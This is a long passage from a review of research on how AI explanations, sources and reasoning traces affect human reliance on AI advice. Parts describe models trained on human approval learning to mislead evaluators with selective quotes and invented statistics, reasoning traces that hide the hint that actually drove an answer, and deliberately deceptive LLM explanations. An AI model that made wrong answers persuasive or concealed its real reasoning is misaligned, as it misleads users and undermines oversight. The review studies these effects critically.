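### Explanations that can settle the question

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this difference accounts for most of the field's mixed results. Fok and Weld think an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer.

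They compare mazes to what computer scientists call NP-complete problems. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may take an enormous search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. Similarly, a person who is shown a route through a maze can quickly confirm the AI's right answers and spend time only on the mazes where it failed.

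Even a bad AI can then be useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let people see exactly when it is right. A person who accepts those answers and does the rest alone will score

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

where *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's own. Someone who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82%, and someone who is 50% accurate reaches 55%.

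Feature attributions seldom allow this kind of check. Fok and Weld compare two explanations that look alike because both highlight passages of text. The first supports the answer that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm by highlighting the sentence that says so in a trusted encyclopaedia article, which is all the reader needs to check the answer. The second supports the verdict that a film review is positive by highlighting its praise for the special effects and the theme. The review goes on to call the film terrible, but a reader who looked only at the highlights would not know that. The highlights may accurately show what swayed the model even though its answer is wrong.

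Fok and Weld sorted 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. Five did, in mazes, trivia and other question answering, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, which include two of Bansal's tasks, they did better, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is very consistent, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public. A stronger test would have people who don't know the results do the sorting.

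Fok and Weld think explanations seldom help by exposing a bad reason, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. An AI often gives a believable reason for a wrong answer, so there is no obvious fault. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a person who rejects the answer because of the reason will then make a mistake. Even someone who avoids both problems learns only that the explanation is bad, and must still solve the problem from scratch.

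Even in a maze, an explanation may not be enough to verify an answer. If a suggested route crosses a wall, that route fails, but another may exist. To check which of three exits is closest, a person needs to see the shortest route to each, not just a valid route to one. Some answers can't be verified with any explanation. A judge can't verify a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, however good the reasons for it, because the outcome depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

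This argument gives one possible reason why an explanation can score well on technical measures without improving decisions. Fidelity and faithfulness describe how well an explanation matches the model, but the person deciding needs to know whether the answer is correct. Fok and Weld accept that faithfulness therefore hardly matters for a single decision. A complete list of a model's weights is faithful but doesn't help anyone check its answer. A proof can show that an answer is right even if its writer guessed the answer first and the proof doesn't reflect how they reached it. They limit this claim to individual decisions, and an auditor who wants to know whether a bail model uses race still needs a faithful explanation.

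People don't always check an explanation just because they can. People could check the lines in Vasconcelos's small mazes as well as those in the large ones, but the lines in the small mazes didn't reduce over-reliance. Buçinca's participants could have spotted the missing ingredient in the AI's list, but with the simple designs they mostly didn't. An explanation probably has to make checking possible, save real effort and reach someone who has a reason to check.

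Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by how each case turns out. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records, the AI predicts that both will repay, and one of them defaults. By the usual definition, a lender who followed both predictions relied on the AI appropriately in one case and over-relied on it in the other, even though the lender could not have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person followed the AI when it was more likely than the person to be right. This is a fairer test of judgement in uncertain cases, but it requires estimates of how accurate the person and the AI each are on similar cases.

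### Evidence for and against

Designers can leave out the recommendation, since it may tempt people to stop thinking. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed replacing recommendations with "evaluative AI", in which the user considers a possible answer and the system shows the evidence for and against it without saying which answer is best. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could see the evidence for and against that diagnosis, then do the same for heart failure. Miller would keep existing methods, since feature attributions and similar cases can supply the evidence. He also accepts that recommendations may be better in some settings, such as making decisions on a very large scale.

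Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version using weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly a fact favours a hypothesis. In its usual form, it is

weight of evidence = log(*P*(fact | hypothesis true) ÷ *P*(fact | hypothesis false))

In an invented example, 60% of patients with pneumonia have a fever, compared with 20% of similar patients without pneumonia. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm is positive, so a fever is evidence for pneumonia. If 10% of patients with pneumonia have a clear X-ray, compared with 40% of those without, the ratio is a quarter and its logarithm is negative, so a clear X-ray is evidence against pneumonia.

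In behavioural experiments, people who used this system made more accurate decisions than people who saw a recommendation or only an explanation, and they relied on the AI less. Under-reliance was slightly higher than with a recommendation, as one would expect, since people who don't see an AI's answer will sometimes miss a right one.

*A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 study by Cabitza and colleagues, which found that showing physicians evidence for and against a diagnosis barely improved their accuracy. The physicians did value the chance to reflect and felt more confident in their final decisions. Bansal similarly found that highlighting evidence for both answers improved only people's attitudes.

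These results may differ because of how much the evidence reveals. A list of considerations on both sides stops people from copying an answer, but they still have to weigh the list, and it may not contain anything that settles the matter. Fok and Weld count evaluative AI as a form of cognitive forcing and note that it takes users more time and effort.

### Asking instead of telling

A system can also make people reason by asking them a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether the reasoning in socially divisive statements was logically valid. Some got no help, some got an AI's explanation of what was right or wrong with the reasoning, and some got the same information phrased as a question.

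Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* describes one statement which claimed that violent video games cause aggression, on the grounds that one player had stabbed another after losing a game. The question version asked whether one player's aggression meant that anyone who played such games would be aggressive too. It pointed to the weak step in the argument and let readers judge for themselves.

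People who saw questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than people who saw explanations or had no help. MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, reports 210 participants and adds that questions also increased people's wish to verify information with other sources, though wanting to verify information doesn't show that they would do it.

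The AI in this experiment was always correct, so the experiment did not test whether questions protect people from over-relying on a mistaken AI. People who saw its explanations could have scored perfectly by agreeing with it, which means their mistakes came from not accepting good advice. Questions may have worked because people resist an AI that tells them they are wrong about a divisive subject and are more willing to reach the same conclusion themselves. A badly chosen question could lead someone to doubt a sound argument, particularly as "does it follow that...?" hints that the answer is no. The reported advantage was for flawed statements, where that hint is correct.

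Designers have nevertheless taken up the idea. Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* cites Danry's study and presents questions as a way to reduce over-reliance. Microsoft also warns that such remedies can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

Danry's questions concerned the logic of a single statement. Fischer and colleagues wanted questions for a doctor choosing a treatment with an AI's help, where several options may be reasonable. They started from Liao's bank of questions that users ask about AI and reversed it so that the system asks the questions. They combined it with two tools from teaching. A list of Socratic questions probes a person's assumptions, reasons and alternatives, and Bloom's taxonomy ranks mental tasks from remembering up to evaluating and creating.

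The resulting questions go beyond how the model works. Fischer and colleagues think a doctor may need to ask what is missing from the data, whether everyone has overlooked a treatment, or how a recommendation fits with the rest of the patient's care. They also see a legal use for such questions, because the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on them.

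The researchers evaluated the taxonomy in education, where they found that it was applicable and had the benefits they expected, but this is not evidence that doctors who answer such questions treat patients better. The case for that comes from earlier research, which found that reflection improved diagnostic accuracy. Busy doctors may also come to click through a routine question without thinking, as people do with other prompts.

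### Sources, contradictions and original documents

Chatbots give people different material to check, because they explain their answers in fluent text and can link to the documents behind a claim. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) began with a study in which people thought aloud while using a language model's answers, then ran an experiment. The think-aloud study suggested that three features of an answer affected whether people relied on it: its explanation, any inconsistencies in the explanation, and its sources.

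In the experiment, explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Inconsistencies in an explanation reduced over-reliance. Clickable sources worked best. They led people to follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often, which most explanations in earlier experiments had failed to do.

An inconsistency is useful because a reader can notice it without knowing the answer. For example, if a river is described as longer than another but the lengths given show the opposite, something must be wrong. But this protects people only from explanations that contradict themselves, and training a model to write more consistently may remove the inconsistency without correcting the error.

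It is less clear that sources help because people read them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering experiment in which over-reliance was lower when sources were listed, although participants clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. The experimenters had chosen sources with correct, high-quality information. Warren and colleagues suspect that people responded to how credible the sources looked. If so, a chatbot that attached a link to a credible-looking source to a false claim might gain the same trust, and the benefit would not carry over to everyday use.

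Warren and colleagues therefore put the evidence itself on the screen. They asked 208 crowd workers to consider eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and the two documents it had based the verdict on. Participants could click to open the documents. One group saw only a restatement of the verdict and percentage in place of a real explanation. Another read reasons for the verdict. A third read why the model was more or less certain, for example because the two documents conflicted. The researchers varied whether the model was right and how certain it was.

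In the pilot for this study, volunteers had to decide whether a claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. This may have been a sensible way to do the task, but it meant the pilot revealed little about explanations. Warren and colleagues then asked participants to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, and gave them five minutes per claim.

In the main experiment, participants overwhelmingly said the documents were the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. They used the documents less often when they also had a written explanation, but consulted them when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents.

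This is good evidence that people value documents they can easily open, but weaker evidence that documents improve decisions. Usefulness ratings measure attitudes rather than decisions, and the option to ask for more research makes caution look better than it is. Someone who chose that option every time would avoid accepting wrong verdicts without ever settling a claim. The link with trust could exist because sceptical people look for documents, or because reading documents makes people sceptical.

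The drop in the use of documents matters for designers who plan to show both documents and explanations. A written explanation gives people a reason not to open the documents, and they may do so only if something in the explanation looks wrong. They could therefore miss an error in a convincing explanation, even when the documents would have exposed it. Participants also tried to work out how reliable each document's source was, although the researchers had deliberately removed the sources' names. If the names were shown, some people might judge the evidence better, and others might judge it by the name alone.

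## Fluent explanations and reasoning traces from language models

A language model usually generates both an answer and the reasons for it, whereas LIME and SHAP explain another model's output. It can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. Its developer can make the text longer, more confident or more persuasive without making the answer more accurate. Readers who don't know the subject may have little to judge the answer by except how convincing the text sounds. They can be misled even when nobody has instructed the model to deceive them.

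### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each as true or false, with one of five kinds of help. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers, and half were false. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, wrote the explanations using the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, and it judged 78% of the claims correctly.

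| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people scored 74% with explanations and 73% with the paragraphs, and they took one minute per claim with explanations, compared with two and a half with the paragraphs. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people with explanations did worse than people with no help at all. They spent about as long on its wrong explanations as on its right ones, so they apparently did not find the wrong ones suspicious. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia.

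When people rejected a wrong explanation, it was most often because ChatGPT had contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT was given the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It called the claim false, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York.

The figures also show how good a model must be before its explanations are worth having. If people behave as they did here and the model is right on a share *a* of claims, explanations beat the paragraphs when

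87*a* + 35(1 − *a*) > 79*a* + 54(1 − *a*)

which requires *a* to be above about 70%. ChatGPT was only slightly above that level. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so their explanations probably raise people's average score by more, but that doesn't help anyone recognise the mistakes that remain.

Showing people arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but they lost much of the benefit of ChatGPT's right answers. They had to choose between two arguments, and ChatGPT could make the wrong one sound plausible. To defend a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it wrote that he ranked third in career wins; he actually ranked fifth. Bansal's highlights for both answers had a similar drawback.

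Adding the paragraphs to the explanation did not clearly help either. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who had both scored 43% and people who had only the paragraphs scored 54%, although both groups spent more than two and a half minutes per claim. Each group had 16 people, so that gap is uncertain. The experiment also had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so some of the harm may have come from the verdict rather than the explanation.

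### What readers can tell from the text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its right answers tend to have higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Chatbots don't normally show these probabilities, so users have to judge from the wording whether an answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of this information the wording conveys.

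Their 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers then measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones:

discrimination = *P*(confidence in a random right answer > confidence in a random wrong answer)

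On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, the models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Most of the information in those probabilities about the models' mistakes did not reach the participants.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. This result depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence ranged evenly from low to high, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right and PaLM 2 only 50%. Participants may have expected the accuracy they were used to from chatbots. The choice of questions less easily explains why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' own probabilities separated the two much better on the same questions.

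A second experiment varied the length of the text and how sure it sounded. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and a level of certainty, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in an answer when the text was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version). Most participants didn't know the subject, and readers who did might have made better use of the extra detail. When participants replaced a model's answer to an exam question with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

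Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for an answer with a low probability. People judged the accuracy of these answers better and were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Such wording would still be useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

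An AI's confidence may also affect how people see their own abilities. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after the AI was gone. In another experiment it describes, by Fernandes and colleagues, people who had a language model's help scored about three points higher on law-test questions but overestimated their scores by about four points. Koch suggests that people find it hard to distinguish understanding an explanation from merely having read a fluent one. This would be a new form of the illusion of explanatory depth, but neither experiment tested this idea directly.

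### Explanations that try harder to persuade

If longer and more confident text raises confidence, a deliberately persuasive explanation might make people follow an AI even more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Half used census records to judge whether someone's income was above a threshold, and half used school records to judge whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions. One group saw only these, and the others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The text appeared word by word, as it does in a chatbot, and people learned after each of the 20 cases whether they had been right.

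Accuracy did not differ reliably between the four groups (p = 0.44), although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and lower accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none (p = 0.03), but more persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further. The increase with somewhat persuasive explanations was not quite significant, and reliance declined with the extremely persuasive ones, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off.

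An exploratory analysis suggests why more reliance did not raise accuracy, even though the AI was right in most cases. People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. But with explanations, their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones, so they seemed less able to tell the two apart. Fewer people did better than the AI with the two persuasive kinds of explanation (22.5% and 23.8%) than with predictions alone (30.0%) or neutral explanations (31.2%), but the difference was not significant.

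GPT-4o was already an older model when the results came out. Marusich and colleagues gave the same instructions to newer models and got similar text, so they expect the same pattern, but they did not test the new text on people. The tasks may matter more than the model, since no explanation could have let readers verify these predictions.

### Errors in reasoning traces

A reasoning trace offers more opportunities to catch a mistake, since a reader can examine each step. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people catch such mistakes. Each of their 800 participants saw a picture with a short description of a social situation, and a trace that ended by calling the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. GPT-4V wrote sound traces, and the researchers then introduced an error into most of them by removing an important step, adding a contradiction, or adding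 details that were not in the picture or the description. They also varied the tone, adding words such as "might" and "perhaps" to some traces and "definitely" and "without doubt" to others.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Trace | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
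|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and invented details, but they overlooked about 60% of the missing steps. A missing step is harder to notice than a contradiction in the text because the reader has to know what should have been there. Some readers may also have thought the step was too obvious to state, and in some cases they may have been right.

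People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as people who had read a sound trace. Those who noticed an error reported much less trust than those who missed it (1.99 versus 3.12). Noticing the error may not have caused the lower trust, because people who disliked the verdict may have looked harder for one. The moral questions also had no answer that everyone would accept, which made it easy to judge the reasoning by its conclusion.

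Tone affected how often people reported errors, but not their agreement or trust. People reported an error in 50.4% of traces with a hedged tone, 47.0% with the original wording and 40.5% with a confident tone. These averages are too low to cover only flawed traces, so they probably include sound ones. Part of the drop may therefore be fewer false alarms. But Park and colleagues found the largest effect for traces with a missing step, which suggests that confident wording made people miss some real errors. Ordinary readers may miss even more, since nobody asks them whether the reasoning contains a mistake.

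Missing steps also seem to be common. When researchers had GPT-5.2 examine traces from six models, it found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of them, more than any other error. Two people reviewed a sample and agreed with 92% of GPT-5.2's labels. However, the exact share is uncertain because AI judges' ability to find omissions varied greatly with the wording of the question.

### Formats that people like and formats that help

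A clearer layout might make errors easier to find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people at a US university to look for errors that the researchers had inserted into some of GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. The solutions were shown in six formats, including a plain series of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a breakdown of the problem into smaller questions.

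Participants picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time in the plain format, 90.5% with smaller questions and 57.1% with a plan. The format with a plan got the most votes for overall favourite, 13 against 11 for the plain format. The difference is small, but people did not clearly prefer the format in which they were best at finding errors.

Lim and colleagues also stress that people raised false alarms on 7.7% of correct solutions in the plain format and about 20% in the two more structured ones. Those percentages would fit about two false alarms in 26 solutions for the plain format and five in 24 or 26 for each of the others, so chance could easily explain the gap. The difference in locating errors is larger and more convincing. But each format needed its own inserted error, and some may have been easier to spot than others. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, which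 let them compare a faulty solution with correct ones.

These solutions had only about four steps. Raw traces can be far longer, and people interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) called them too long, repetitive and poorly structured. They lost track of the reasoning when a model corrected itself or jumped to a new point. To check a step, they often had to go beyond the trace, by searching the web or relying on what they already knew.

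### Whether full traces help people decide

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested full reasoning traces on high-school graduates who could follow the subject but would struggle to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people.

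| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw full traces accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. The gap between the two rates grew from 6 percentage points to 21, as much as it did with arguments for and against. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept answers whether they are right or wrong, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference, but these figures don't support that conclusion about traces. Their description fits the one-sided argument better, because acceptance of wrong answers rose slightly with it. Each percentage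 comes from only about 100 judgements, so most of the differences between groups could be chance.

This result is more hopeful for traces than Si's was for short explanations, perhaps because of how traces look when a model is struggling. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. A confusing trace may have been a useful warning. If so, a company that turns its traces into tidy summaries could remove that warning. People who saw summaries did accept fewer right answers than people who saw full traces, but the study was too small to settle the point.

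People were poor judges of which text showed how the AI had worked. In 56.5% of cases, they said the full trace helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided argument. R1 wrote the trace before answering, whereas a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the argument afterwards to defend R1's answer, so the ratings reflected how plausible each text seemed.

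Even a real trace may leave out what produced the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which models followed a planted hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither mentioned it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that when a model's decision to refuse or comply with a request was evident early on, later reasoning rarely changed it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that the text of a correct response gives little indication of which steps affected the answer. Readers can't detect this because an argument can be complete and convincing without mentioning the real cause. Identifying the cause requires changing the hint or a step and running the model again.

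### Training on human approval

Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve a wrong answer because it looks right, training can reward the model for making wrong answers look better, even if nobody intends it.

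Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe the problem with three scores:

- *R*\* measures whether an output is correct.
- *R*_human measures whether a person approves it.
- *R*_train is the automatic imitation of human approval that training increases.

Earlier research showed that models can exploit *R*_train, for example by writing summaries that score well on automatic metrics but are barely readable. People would reject such summaries, so the harm is limited. Wen and colleagues asked whether training also raises *R*_human without raising *R*\*, which would mean the model had become better at fooling people.

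The researchers trained small models, with about seven billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and another with one that had learned from general preference data for chatbots. In the other task, the model wrote computer programs. There were too few human ratings to train on, so they rewarded the model when its program passed two simple tests, like those people had written to check programs in a pilot study.

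Paid evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs they approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
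| Questions, chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training the models raised approval by 6 to 14 points but made their outputs hardly more correct. In the first version of the question task, evaluators then did worse than if they had guessed between the two answers. They used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they had not become careless. When the researchers rewarded the models for being correct, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. The likely cause was therefore the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

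Wen and colleagues also found that, before training, the model often argued for one answer and ended up supporting the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and it backed them with selective quotations or invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. Training had thus removed the kind of contradiction that most often alerted Si's participants to a mistake. The model's wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs now passed more often.

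The models were small even for 2024, and the time limits made checking difficult. Three minutes is not long to search a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Evaluators with more time or expertise might have caught more of the errors. The result is still another reason to distrust ratings as a measure of how good an explanation is. If developers train a model on such ratings, its explanations may score higher because their mistakes have become harder to spot.

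Later studies have found effects that approval training could help explain, but they have not isolated its effect. Palod and colleagues suspect that this training made the one-sided arguments in their study persuasive, because it rewards text that satisfies readers, but they did not compare models with and without it. Marusich, Park and Lim also used models that were already trained, so their experiments can't separate the persuasive effect of approval training from that of fluent writing alone.

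## Language-model explanations written to deceive

Training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing without anyone intending it. Someone can also deliberately ask a language model to argue for an answer they know is false. The resulting text defends the answer itself, unlike the rule lists in the bail study, which hid how a model worked. Two experiments tested how readily people believe such text, and three papers from 2026 tested ways to protect people from AI persuasion.

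### False verdicts on news headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, collected 11,780 ratings of true and false news headlines from 589 Americans. Participants rated each of 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only a verdict, such as "This is TRUE", while others also saw reasons for it. Another 610 people did the same with trivia statements. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), the preprint of this study, pools the two groups, so its sample is larger (1,192 people).

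GPT-3 wrote an honest and a deceptive explanation for each headline. A program picked explanations that stayed close to the headline and repeated few words, and the researchers checked the explanations' facts and logic. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported it with details of a nationwide bus tour.

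The table shows average belief after the verdict, calculated from the study's regression results.

| Statement | Right verdict | Right verdict and reasons | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False trivia | 2.29 | 2.27 | 3.48 | 3.47 |
| True trivia | 3.81 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 2.25 |

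The wrong verdict misled people more than the deceptive reasons did. Compared with a right verdict, it raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Deceptive reasons added a further 0.25 points to each shift. With both, people believed false headlines more than true ones. Danry and colleagues report larger effects on true headlines, of 1.72 points for the verdict and 0.72 for the reasons, but those figures measure how much the effects on true and false headlines differ, not how far belief in true headlines fell.

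With trivia, deceptive explanations made no reliable difference. People may have known so little about the answers that a verdict alone was enough to sway them. At least one trivia item was also mislabelled. The preprint lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the explanation that it is orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. Honest explanations moved people's ratings of false headlines by 0.39 points on average, and deceptive ones moved them by 0.68. For true headlines, the figures were 0.54 and 0.94. The researchers had not planned this comparison. It favours deceptive explanations because people's first ratings already leaned towards the truth, which left honest explanations less room to move them.

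A rough calculation can allow for how much room the ratings had to move. Nearly all the revisions went towards the AI's verdict, so the starting ratings can be estimated from the final ones, at about 2.0 for false headlines and 3.3 for true ones. For false headlines, honest explanations moved people about 39% of the way to the end of the scale that matched the AI's verdict, and deceptive ones moved them 22%. For true headlines, honest explanations moved them 31% and deceptive ones 41%. By this measure, deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones only when they argued against a true headline.

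### Who resisted the deceptive explanations

An explanation is logically valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is true. One headline in the study was about the news channel Newsmax planning to expand. The explanation given in support of it was that the channel supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both facts could be true of a channel with no plans to expand, so the explanation is not logically valid.

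When the AI called a false headline true, average belief in the headline was 2.35 with an invalid explanation and 2.58 with a valid one (p = 0.02). Validity made no reliable difference for true headlines or trivia. The results suggest that invalid explanations still affected belief in false headlines, since average belief was 1.78 when the AI used one to support calling the headline false, compared with 2.35 when it used one to support calling the headline true. Danry and colleagues nevertheless say they found no such effect.

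Even the smaller claim is uncertain, because each headline had only one deceptive explanation. The valid and invalid explanations therefore accompanied different headlines, some of which may have been easier to believe. The analysis also appears to include people who saw no explanation, since it covers all 11,780 ratings rather than only the 6,000 from people who saw one.

Danry and colleagues measured participants' cognitive reflection with questions whose tempting first answer is wrong. People who do well on such tests are usually better at spotting false news, but in this study the scores did not reliably predict how much the AI misled participants.

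When the AI labelled a false headline true, people whose trust in the AI was one standard deviation higher believed the headline about 0.3 points more, whether or not they saw reasons. However, they reported their trust after the task, so being persuaded may have raised their trust, rather than trust making them easier to persuade.

In a study by Danry and colleagues, people who thought they knew a topic were slightly less likely to believe false headlines, but deceptive explanations removed most of that advantage. When the AI gave only a wrong verdict, people who rated their knowledge one standard deviation higher believed false headlines 0.16 points less. When it also gave deceptive reasons, the difference was only 0.05 points. The researchers suggest that people who think they know a topic may be more susceptible to deceptive explanations, but these people did not become more gullible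 than others. Participants also rated their knowledge after reading the AI's text, and a detailed explanation may have made them feel better informed.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong exam answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) used longer explanations and varied the kind of argument in them. Their 205 participants, from a US university and Mechanical Turk, each saw 40 exam questions with an AI's answer and explanation. The AI got 10 of the questions right and 30 wrong. A language model wrote the explanations, and the researchers used other models to help filter out the least convincing ones.

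The explanations differed along four dimensions:

- reasoning, such as an analogy or a series of steps
- evidence, such as citations and statistics, or equations
- tone, which could be neutral, flattering or sympathetic
- layout, either plain or with visual emphasis

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating. The researchers then calculated what they call the trust miscalibration gap for each question *q* and framing *s*:

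gap(*q*, *s*) = average trust in a wrong answer with framing *s* − average trust in a right answer with a benign explanation

A gap of zero means people trust wrong and right answers equally, and a positive gap means they trust the wrong ones more.

| Main reason for the rating | Share of ratings (wrong / right answers) | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% / 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
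| Own knowledge | 19.9% / 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Trust in AI | 14.4% / 10.6% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

In Fan, Zhang and Yuan's study, people could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent: across all ratings, average trust was about 4.8 for right answers and 4.4 for wrong ones. When people based their ratings on the explanation, the difference was only 0.06 points, which could easily be chance. The paper's conclusion that people trusted wrong and right answers almost equally is true of these ratings, but less so of all ratings together.

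Much of the contrast between the first two rows may come from how the ratings were grouped. Participants chose a reason after seeing the answer and explanation, and the option for own knowledge said that they were confident in the answer regardless of the explanation. People who recognised a right answer would tend to choose that option and report high trust, which would put their ratings in the second row. The first row would be left with questions that people couldn't answer for themselves, where right and wrong answers might look alike however the AI argued for them.

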